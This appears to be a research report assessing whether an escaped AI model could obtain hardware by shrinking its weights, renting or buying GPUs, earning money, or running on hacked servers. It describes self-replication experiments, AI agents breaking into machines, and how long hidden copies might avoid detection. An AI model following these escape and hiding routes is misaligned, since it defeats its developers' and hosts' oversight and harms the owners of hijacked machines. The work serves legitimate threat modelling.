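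The evidence that a model keeps its capability after this much compression is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. It then scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, down from 56.5% originally. At 0.58 bits, close to the level assumed in the theft calculation, it scored 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, although the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. Random guessing would score 25%, so the larger model lost about half of its margin over guessing.

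The researchers suggest that larger models may compress even better, but for the largest one, with 70 billion weights, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not what the model could do. They ran no agent tasks on any model. Their calculation also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which the victim might notice, and it assumes that sending more data doesn't raise the chance of detection.

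Even if compression works as well as hoped, it doesn't make the model easier to host. The thief has to expand the 113 GB file before using it, and running 1.8 trillion weights would then take about 1,800 GB of memory at 8 bits or a little over 1,000 GB at 4. Retraining the model to repair the damage from compression takes even more, because ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 29 terabytes for this model. That is about fourteen nodes of B300s. Some retraining methods need less hardware, but a thief who relied on this kind of compression would probably need the most hardware just after the theft, when the developer is most likely to be looking for the copy.

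### What fits on one consumer GPU

Someone who only wants a capable model in a small space can download one. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a single top gaming GPU, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, match the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500 at the time. In July 2025, for example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December, and the best model of August 2025, GPT-5, scored 69. (Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so these scores are not comparable with those in the previous section.)

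Epoch AI's research overview, *Open-weight models*, dates the measure to August 2025, more than a year ago, and lists no later edition. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Newer measurements compare open models of any size with the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks the lag was six to seven months in October. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 in simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Epoch AI reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into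 working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 needs about 440 GB of memory at 4 bits, far more than a gaming PC has. Small models presumably trail further behind on this kind of work.

Switching to a small open model also changes what hosting controls could achieve, because its weights have not escaped and running it may be legal. An escaped AI could use such a model as an assistant, and no developer would be looking for the model.

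### Mistral Large 4 at three sizes

The table applies these results to the model from the previous section. Nobody has published a 30-billion-weight distillation of that model, so the row for one is an estimate based on DeepSeek's distillation. The speeds are upper limits for a single conversation, set by how fast the GPUs can read the weights. Real speeds are much lower. Kim's 3-bit file, for example, generated 89 tokens a second on a GPU where the same calculation gives a limit of nearly 180.

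| Version | Memory for the weights | GPUs | Speed limit (tokens a second) | Expected capability | Places it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (8 bits) | 1,060 GB | 8 B300s or 16 H200s | 1,200 on B300s | The original's | Data centres with recent GPU servers |
| 4 bits | 610 GB | 4 B200s | About 900 | Nearly the same on short tasks, perhaps 10–15% lower on real-world ones, weaker in long conversations | Half of a recent server, or an older eight-GPU one with little room to work |
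| Distilled to 30 billion weights, 4 bits | About 17 GB | 1 gaming GPU | About 100 | About four-fifths of the original's score on short tests, probably less on long tasks | A gaming PC, an office workstation or almost any rented GPU |

The memory required falls by a factor of about 35 between the second and third rows. The 4-bit version saves money but still needs expensive equipment that somebody probably monitors. Only the distilled version could run unnoticed among millions of ordinary computers, but it also loses the most capability.

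### Does hiding cost the skill needed to hide?

If a copy small enough to escape notice were too weak to stay hidden, hardware controls would be much stronger than they first appear, because every host worth worrying about would be large enough to find.

The best evidence of lost capability comes from long agent tasks. Models compressed to the usual 3 bits fall further behind on these than on short tasks, and so do open models. This matters because a hidden copy has to keep a machine running for months, recover when something breaks and avoid giving anyone a reason to look. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) points out that average scores don't show how a given loss affects an agent when each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

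Hiding also leaves little room for error, unlike the benchmark that allowed Gemma ten failed commands per task. Suppose that one action in 10,000 gives a copy away. After 10,000 actions, the chance that nobody has noticed it is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If compression made such mistakes 2.5 times as common, as it did Gemma's calls to missing tools, the chance would fall to 8%. But compression barely increased these mistakes in the Qwen-3.6 models, and for a model like that the chance would stay close to 37%.

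The argument has weaknesses even for models that do get worse. A small copy needs less skill to stay hidden, because it doesn't have to raise $128 an hour for a node or explain to a provider what it is doing. On a neglected PC, it may go unnoticed as long as the owner doesn't look. A copy running slowly from ordinary memory avoids the trade-off, since it keeps its full ability without a GPU. An operator could also use the full model for a few hours of difficult work and a small one the rest of the time. Hiding does seem to reduce a given model's skill at a given time, but it doesn't always reduce the skills the model needs to stay hidden.

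The argument weakens further over time, because small models improve every year. In Epoch AI's data, the 32-billion-weight distillation of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. By May, an 8-billion-weight distillation of R1's next version scored 61%. If the lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, by about mid-2027 a gaming PC could run a model comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. The longer lag on multi-step cyber work may push that date back, but probably not by many years.

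An escaped model doesn't improve while it is stored. Better compression could fit it into less memory, as Kim's method did for Qwen3.8-27B, but most progress will come from new models, many of which anyone will be able to download.

Whether this progress makes hiding easier depends on how quickly detection improves. Large cloud providers may use the latest models to detect intruders. A small copy would always be 6 to 12 months behind those models, so its progress might not help it hide. Most owners of home computers don't look for hidden software any more carefully than they did a year ago, so the skill needed to go unnoticed there may hardly change while small models keep getting better.

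## Could an escaped model rent or buy the hardware?

An escaped copy that keeps the model's full ability and runs at a useful speed needs at least one GPU server. Anthony Aguirre told Gulf News that an AI system could contact a cloud provider and find a way to run there. Whether this would work depends on what the provider requires of its customers, what it charges and whether it has a server available.

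### Who rents out GPUs

The largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Opening an account usually takes a payment card and a phone number, and new customers generally have to request permission before starting large GPU machines. The hyperscalers sell H100s mainly as whole eight-GPU machines, which suits a large model. GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) puts the hourly price per GPU at about $6.88 from AWS, $10.98 from Google and $12.29 from Azure. AWS also sells prepaid blocks of time. The current edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists an eight-H100 node on these terms at just under $48 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU.

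Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out GPUs, are usually cheaper. Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026 to $4.50 an hour for an H100, $5.40 for an H200, $8.50 for a B200 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price, a node of eight B300s costs $76 an hour, well below the $128 implied by Digital Matters' comparison with Mistral's own prices.

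Each neocloud decides what to require of its customers. NVIDIA runs a service that introduces customers to the neoclouds it works with. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* require users to register with a business email address and confirm that they can sign agreements for their organisation. The service hides each side's identity from the other while they select a partner and negotiate. A business email address is weak evidence of who someone is, but the neocloud can ask for more before it signs.

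Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people and companies rent out their own GPUs, from gaming cards to data-centre servers, at prices they set. Vast.ai's guide *Billing* explains that customers buy credit in advance, by card or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase or Crypto.com, and pay for the GPU by the second. When the credit runs out, the machine stops but the customer's files stay on it, and storage charges continue. An escaped model that ran out of credit would therefore stop running, but its weights would still be there if someone topped up the account. IntuitionLabs lists H100s on Vast.ai from $1.49 an hour, the lowest price in its comparison.

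Akash is a network of independent providers that customers can pay in cryptocurrency. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on Akash's own website, lists Akash's price as $2.73 per H100-hour. Opening a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a name or a bank, which is why networks like this often come up in discussions of escaped AI.

The table shows what a node of eight H100s would cost for a month of 730 hours.

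| Type of provider | Example | Price per H100-hour | Eight GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Azure, on demand | $12.29 | $71,800 |
| Hyperscaler | AWS, prepaid block | $5.97 | $34,900 |
| Neocloud | Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $26,300 |
| Crypto-paid network | Akash | $2.73 | $15,900 |
| Marketplace | Vast.ai, lowest price | $1.49 | $8,700 |

The last figure is optimistic because the cheapest marketplace offers may be for single GPUs, and eight GPUs in different buildings wouldn't make a usable node.

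### What the rent comes to

Narahari cites a market median of about $3.39 per H100-hour. At $2.50–4, a range around that median, an eight-GPU node costs $14,600–23,400 a month. The next table scales this cost to the hardware estimates from earlier sections.

| H100 nodes | GPUs | Monthly rent | What they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $14,600–23,400 | Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, with little room to work |
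| 20 | 160 | $292,000–467,000 | One copy of a model with 10 trillion weights |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $14.6–23.4 million | About 100 copies of GPT-5.5 Pro, if Li's central estimate of its size is right |

A single node costs about as much as one or two well-paid engineers, which is a minor expense for a state or a criminal group that has stolen a model. Twenty nodes cost as much as a medium-sized company's payroll, and a thousand would cost $175–280 million a year, which only a large business could pay for long.

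Renting in bulk can lower the price, but the customer has to commit for years. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China offered 128 H100 servers for 84,000 yuan each per month, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. This is 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. The contract runs for five years, so the customer would commit to paying about 645 million yuan, or $92 million, for all 128 servers.

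An operator who needs the full model only occasionally can pay very little. Three hours on Nebius's B300 node cost $228, and in that time the node could run about 150 agents on Mistral Large 4. The monthly figures above apply only if the model runs continuously.

### Finding a free machine

Money may not be enough, because GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand machines of every type were sold out in early 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, had trouble locating even eight nodes of H100s or H200s. Half the providers it asked were sold out, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes. Most GPUs go to customers who sign for at least six months, and large neoclouds prefer a year or more.

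The shortage has continued into the autumn. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a customer in China offered up to 100,000 yuan per server per month to rent H100 servers for three months and found none, even though the highest going rate in the region later that month was 87,000 yuan. Rents have risen accordingly since January, by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Ornn Data figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

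The GPU shortage happens to make it harder for an escaped model to rent hardware. A provider with a waiting list can choose its customers, and has little reason to choose an unknown one that wants a few nodes for a short time. Large requests are the hardest to fill, since a single node may come free at any moment but twenty in the same building rarely do. However, the shortage has also led some customers to divide up the clusters they rent and sublet the parts, according to SemiAnalysis. The provider then knows who signed the contract but not necessarily who is using the GPUs. The shortage could also end, as the previous one did. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025, neoclouds were competing on price to fill their machines.

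### Can AI agents get the money and the machine?

Researchers have been testing parts of this since 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested how close AI agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which they defined as the ability to make money, use it to obtain more computing power, install their own weights on new machines, and change approach when a strategy fails. They built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave each 12 tasks, all easier than the full process. One task was to create a Bitcoin wallet, and another was to set up a small open model on a rented AWS server, with the account already provided.

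The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often failed to create accounts with online services such as email providers, so to test other skills, the researchers supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks. In one run, the agent encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The human overseer ended that browsing session, and the agent tried other approaches but never finished the task.

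Later models did far better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a benchmark that splits self-replication into separate skills. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing resources from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing resources, copying a model onto them and keeping access to them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

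The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. Renting hardware is therefore among the easiest steps for them, at least in a test. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, that a real attempt would require several of these actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and that the models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

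A rough calculation shows why the sequence matters. Suppose that replication has four stages and that a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. Its chance of getting through all four is

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.

But a model that fails can often try again. With three independent attempts at each stage, the chance of passing a stage rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, and the chance of passing all four to about 77%. So the result depends heavily on the consequences of failure. There are none in a benchmark, but a real bank or cloud provider may close the account and look for others like it.

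These results cover models released up to October 2025, which predate those that took part in the July 2026 attack, and the institute has not published a newer figure for the same tasks. John Thickstun told Gulf News that he would find fears of an AI takeover of the internet more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. RepliBench provides some evidence that models have the individual skills, but not that a model that needs at least one node to run could complete the whole process.

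### Earning the rent

A model without money can't rent hardware from Vast.ai or buy AWS's blocks of time, because both require payment in advance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines how an AI agent could fund itself. Agents struggle to open bank accounts because they have no legal identity, so according to the paper they would probably depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Some companies already sell both model output and cloud computing for cryptocurrency.

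The paper also mentions a 2025 case in which an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An H100 node costs $3,360–5,376 a week, so the agent's earnings would have paid for six to ten hours.

The comparison is less reassuring if one installation runs many agents. Two H100 nodes can hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits with enough working memory for about 64 agents, each with a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Renting the nodes costs $40–64 an hour, so each agent would have to earn $0.63–1.00 an hour to cover it. The blogging agent earned about $1.19 an hour, assuming it worked around the clock.

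Sixty-four agents probably couldn't all earn that much from blog posts, because they would compete for the same readers and a website could remove them all at once. A single week's income is also weak evidence. Still, the required wage is low enough that legal online work might cover the rent of a trillion-weight model if the agents were good at it. Larger models cost more to run. At Li's central estimate, Claude Fable 5 would need seven H100 nodes at 8 bits, which rent for $140–224 an hour, so each of 64 agents would have to earn $2.20–3.50 an hour. Theft could bring in money faster, but it would give the victims a reason to look for the thief.

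Very simple software may be able to rent and pay for servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent ordinary servers with bitcoin and use what they earn to set up more copies. After a person starts the first one, the programs are meant to survive and multiply without help, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The researchers ran the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so they haven't shown that it would survive among real providers. The servers also have no GPUs and rent for a few dollars a month, so each program needs to earn far less than the $14,600 a model would have to earn.

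### Buying the hardware

Buying the hardware removes the risk that a cloud provider will close the account. An H100 costs $25,000–35,000 without the server around it, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts a complete eight-GPU server at $200,000–320,000, or 9 to 22 months of rent at $2.50–4 per GPU-hour. Both companies rent out GPUs, so they have an interest in making ownership look expensive, but their estimates may still be too low for buyers in a hurry. In China, one seller asked 3.4 million yuan (about $490,000) for an H100 server in September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.

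Time is the bigger obstacle for an escaped model. GMI Cloud puts the wait for new servers at 6 to 12 months. A model that has just copied itself out needs hardware sooner than that, though a person with stolen weights could keep them on a disk until the servers arrive.

Workstation cards are easier to get. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, with 96 GB of memory, is on sale to the public. Eight of them have 768 GB, enough to run about 15 agents with long conversations on the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* gives the current price as $16,000, up from about $8,565 at launch in March 2025, so eight cards would cost $128,000. They lack the fast direct links of a data-centre node and would generate text more slowly, but they draw only about 5 kilowatts in total, which an office can supply.

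Second-hand gaming cards cost much less each, but the same model would need at least 26 older cards with 24 GB of memory each. They would fill several machines and use about as much power as a data-centre node, but produce much less output. Few people would choose this setup unless better cards were unavailable.

A server also needs somewhere to run. Colocation companies rent out data centre space, with power and a network connection, to customers who bring their own machines. Many older sites can't support a modern GPU server. Shanghai Metals Market describes 20-kilowatt liquid-cooled cabinets replacing ones designed for 7 or 10 kilowatts. A 7-kilowatt cabinet couldn't power even an eight-H100 server.

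Someone has to receive purchased hardware, install it, sign for the space or electricity, and replace parts when they fail. An AI could pay for this work remotely, as any customer could, and the people it hires might not know they are working for an AI. But any of them could ask questions, stop working or talk to the police. A human thief would have no trouble finding someone to plug in a server, so purchased hardware matters most where people are knowingly helping the model.

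### Are open GPU networks already enough?

A crypto investor has claimed that "permissionless" GPU networks, which anyone can use without a company's approval, already give an escaped AI everything it needs. Investors in such networks benefit when others believe the networks are large and impossible to control, so the claim needs checking against the hardware available to rent.

A marketplace's total GPU count overstates how much of its hardware could host a large model. Vast.ai advertises more than 10,000 GPUs, but these belong to many different owners and include gaming cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory. A large model needs its GPUs close together, so only the marketplace's eight-GPU data-centre servers could host a trillion-weight model, and paying customers are already competing for those. Akash's price of $2.73 is for one GPU, and eight available GPUs from eight different providers would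 be almost useless.

Even so, one copy doesn't need much hardware. A commenter on an AI safety forum reported renting three servers with eight H100s each, all within a week and without an identity check. Together they have 1,920 GB of memory, enough for GPT-5.4 at 8 bits by Li's central estimate. The comment seems to date from before the present shortage and describes only one person's experience. But it suggests the investor's claim is roughly right for a single copy of some frontier models, at least when machines are available. The provider didn't have to be a crypto network, either, since Vast.ai is an ordinary company that also accepts cryptocurrency.

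The claim fails at larger scales. A fleet of 1,000 H100 nodes has 8,000 GPUs, which is four-fifths of the number Vast.ai advertises, including gaming cards. An operator who wanted that many would have to go to the neoclouds and hyperscalers, where contracts are long and sellers usually want to know who the customer is.

Another participant in the same forum took nearly the opposite view to the investor's, arguing that an escaped AI's crimes would be hard to prevent but its payments for computing would be relatively easy to stop. The participant added that the more agents the AI ran, the easier they would be to find and shut down. The reply was that stopping the payments means controlling everyone who sells or rents out eight-GPU servers, in every country, when large numbers of GPUs are already in private hands and nobody tracks them. Its main author thought the world could shut an escaped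 AI out of most of the GPU supply, and didn't claim that it could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, only that it might be hard to shut down completely.

The disagreement is mostly about scale. A single copy can rent a node if just one seller is careless, but far fewer sellers have enough spare capacity for a fleet of a thousand nodes. The operator could split the fleet into many small rentals, since separate copies don't need a fast connection between them. But each rental would still need its own machine in a market that is nearly sold out, and together they would cost at least $14.6 million a month.

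## Could it run on hacked servers?

An escaped model that can't pay for hardware could try to run on a hacked server, where it would owe no rent and avoid a provider's checks. But someone, or the model itself, would first have to find a server with enough GPU memory and a security flaw, break in, copy the weights and start the model. The copy would last only until the server's owner noticed it. Researchers have tested the break-in and the copying, and criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines have shown how long an intruder can stay.

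### An agent that broke in and copied itself

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs of such a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, an agent on one machine received a single instruction to break into a second machine, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. Nobody helped it after that. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

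The researchers deliberately made the targets weak. Each one ran a small web application with one easily exploited security flaw, and had no defences to block or report an intruder. Each application also contained login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do.

Three of Alibaba's open Qwen models copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

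| Agent | Weights it copied | GPUs the copy needed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 2 H100s | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 1 A100 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 1 A100 | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 H100s | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 H100s | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs where the agent refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its runs. For a model that is already trying to spread, the rate that excludes refusals is the better guide. The samples are small, though, and the gap between the 122-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight models could be due to chance or to their different agent software.

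Breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. Claude Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its runs and produced a working copy in six. According to Air and colleagues, many runs failed after the break-in because file transfers timed out or the agent's conversation reached its length limit. These problems seem fixable, and the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% for the version released in May 2025 to 81% for the version released in February 2026.

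The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In a single demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each copy attacking the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the test. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of runs succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

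Earlier studies skipped the break-in. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to a review by Air and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under pressure, for example to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. RepliBench, the AISI benchmark described in the previous section, scores each skill separately. Palisade combined the break-in with the copying, but its targets were so easy that its success rates are weak evidence of how attacks on well-defended servers would go.

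### Finding a server with enough GPUs

Palisade's agents had the address of each target, and every target had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet would probably be the main obstacle to real replication, but they didn't test whether the agents could do it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Each hop in the international chain took about 54 minutes. If every copy attacked a new server once in that time and succeeded a third of the time, the number of copies would grow by a third per round. Starting from one copy, reaching 1,000 would take

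ln 1,000 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 24 rounds,

or a little under a day. Few owners would respond that fast. But if only 200 servers in the world had both the right GPUs and a flaw the model could exploit, growth would stop at 200 copies, however skilled the model was.

Nobody seems to have published that number. The closest figure is from the security company Oligo. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that more than 200,000 servers running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024. The count includes some honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers), and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already hacked.

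Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many of these servers have large GPUs. Criminals were already breaking into the servers, and the criminals' software rated any machine with eight ordinary processor cores as a very good find, which suggests that most were small. If one in 1,000 had a full eight-GPU node, there would be about 200 possible hosts for a trillion-weight model, or about 2,000 if one in 100 did. These shares are guesses, and not every such server would be vulnerable. A model that needs only one GPU would have many more possible hosts, including home computers.

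AI agents may also be able to break into servers with better defences. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July faced a real company with its own security staff. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the attack began on 9 July, that the agents had administrator rights over several clusters by 11 July, and that Hugging Face contained them on 13 July. IBTimes UK, however, mentions full control of only one server. The agents were inside for about four days, more than 30 times as long as Palisade's whole chain took. But the machines they entered were processing datasets, which doesn't normally require GPUs, and the agents weren't looking for somewhere to run a model.

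### Neoclouds as targets

Unlike most of the internet, a neocloud has thousands of suitable GPUs in one building, with fast links between them. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue would try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He asked neoclouds to strengthen their defences, and asked developers whose models have strong security skills to help them.

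Asianet Newsable quotes only one direct reply, from Nikesh Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, who offered his company's security products. For the neoclouds, it cites more general statements. CoreWeave says security is integrated across its cloud, and Nebius has added controls and partnered with the security company CrowdStrike. Neither statement addresses an AI seeking GPUs for its own use.

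SemiAnalysis had published evidence for Sutskever's first claim on 30 August, in the article by Nanos and colleagues. Between April and July, its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers with an ordinary customer's access. At some providers, the barriers between customers were so weak that the testers could see information about other customers on the same system, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At one, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run commands on another's machines. All the flaws they found were already public, some for more than three years.

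A model that got through such a barrier could run on GPUs that another customer was paying for. It might not disturb anyone at first, because the testers saw on one provider's monitoring system that many customers' GPUs were idle.

These findings don't show that a neocloud is easy to take over. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many of the 25 providers had serious flaws, and it describes only one case of access to another customer's machines. At several providers, the testers escaped from one layer of isolation but remained inside a second, which they didn't try to escape. Every provider has since fixed the flaws or confirmed that it was installing updates. SemiAnalysis ranks neoclouds and sells research about them, so it benefits from attention to differences in their quality.

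But a large customer has reached a similar view. Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the software company Databricks, said in November that he had found only one neocloud that separated customers well enough to consider. Some "top" neoclouds he had spoken to didn't understand the basics, he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. Nebius had already announced that Databricks chose it after a rigorous evaluation.

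Intruders reached AI infrastructure several times this autumn. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on NVIDIA's Brev cloud platform from 4 to 20 October. The intruders may have obtained keys to customers' machines, though NVIDIA found no sign of misuse. The security company Wiz counted at least nine AI platforms with incidents that month. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that on 24 October somebody broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts servers for Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and gained access to tens of thousands of files.

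The NEAR AI incident comes closest to what an escaped model would need. An attacker ran code on one of the company's inference servers, which already have the hardware and software to run a model. The attacker could have read customers' requests on 8 November, and NEAR AI had closed the access by the next day, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

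The intruders in these cases seem to have wanted data and credentials, and none of the reports describes them hosting a model of their own. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) links the attacks on neoclouds and inference companies to Anthropic's efforts to stop competitors from training on its models' output. Thieves can use a stolen account to query a model without controlling any GPUs. In two cases that Wiz describes, thieves used stolen Amazon credentials to make 2.5 million requests in a total of 43 hours, which would have cost about $100,000 at list prices. For most criminals, this is simpler than hosting a model themselves. An escaped model can't use such an account to run its own weights, so it has more reason than ordinary thieves to take over hardware.

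### What illicit miners have shown

Mining a cryptocurrency means doing calculations that earn new coins. It uses a lot of electricity and hardware, so criminals do it on other people's machines. Like a hidden model, their mining software has to use someone else's computer heavily, for as long as possible, without the owner noticing.

Attackers often use hacked cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. An early edition of Google's *Threat Horizons* report found miners on 86% of the compromised cloud machines it covered, according to Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining*. When a serious flaw in a common web tool became public in December 2025, several groups were using it to install miners within 48 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*.

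The attacks on Ray servers are the most relevant, because the targets were doing AI work. According to The Hacker News (2025), a first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and hit thousands of servers. A different group began a second campaign, possibly in September 2024, and Oligo discovered it in November 2025. If it did begin in September 2024, it ran for 14 months before anyone described it publicly. The group specifically looked for machines with A100s. On one cluster, its miner was using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the monitoring page showed no GPU activity.

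The campaign lasted fourteen months, but many owners may have cleaned up their machines much sooner. The best figure for single break-ins comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. This figure covers every kind of intrusion that Mandiant investigated, including those by spies who try hard to stay hidden, so the time for miners may differ. It leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed.

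If owners were equally likely to discover a copy on any given day, a median of 14 days would mean that the chance of a copy still running after t days is

0.5^(t ÷ 14),

which is 23% after 30 days and about 1% after 90. Real owners vary more than this. Some would notice within hours and others never look, so a few copies would probably last much longer than the formula predicts.

Owners often learn about an intruder from someone else. Mandiant (2026) reports that in its cases, 52% of victims discovered the break-in themselves, 34% heard from an outside body and 14% heard from the attacker. With a hidden model, that 14% wouldn't be notified, because there would be no reason to reveal the break-in. On 17 November, intruders used stolen credentials to start their own programs in customers' clusters on Spot, a service run by the hosting company Rackspace. Rackspace found out from a customer a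 day later, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). It removed the programs and soon decided to close the service.

Victims wouldn't always notice the theft from their bills. At the rents in the previous section, an eight-H100 node costs $20–32 an hour, or about $6,700–10,800 for 14 days. A small customer who normally rents no GPUs would probably notice that. But a company that has reserved a cluster for a year pays the same whether the GPUs are idle or busy, and a university that owns its server would see only a slightly higher electricity bill.

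### Where the comparison with mining fails

Cryptocurrency miners can use almost any computer, because mining divides into small, separate calculations. They earn about as much from a thousand scattered hacked machines as from a thousand in one building, and losing one barely reduces their earnings. A large model needs its GPUs close together, so a thousand scattered gaming PCs couldn't usefully run Mistral Large 4, even though together they have far more memory than it needs.

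The weights are also much larger than a mining program, which is usually a few megabytes. Palisade's agents had to move about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B. At one gigabit per second, that takes at least 16 minutes, and the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes nearly two and a half hours. If the server's owner discovers the copy, the transfer has to start again on another machine.

GPU servers are expensive, and someone is usually waiting to use them. A cryptocurrency miner can use whatever capacity the owner leaves free, but a model has to keep its weights in memory even between requests. Even at 4 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 would nearly fill an eight-H100 node. The owner's next large job would run out of memory and fail, and a technician would investigate. On a home PC, a model that filled a gaming card's memory would make the owner's games stutter or crash. Most people would notice that,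 but few would trace it to an AI.

The idle GPUs that SemiAnalysis saw are an exception, at least for a time. Rents are rising and on-demand machines are sold out, so customers seem to be reserving GPUs before they need them. A hidden copy of a model could run undisturbed on such a cluster until the customer started using the cluster, though that moment would be hard to predict.

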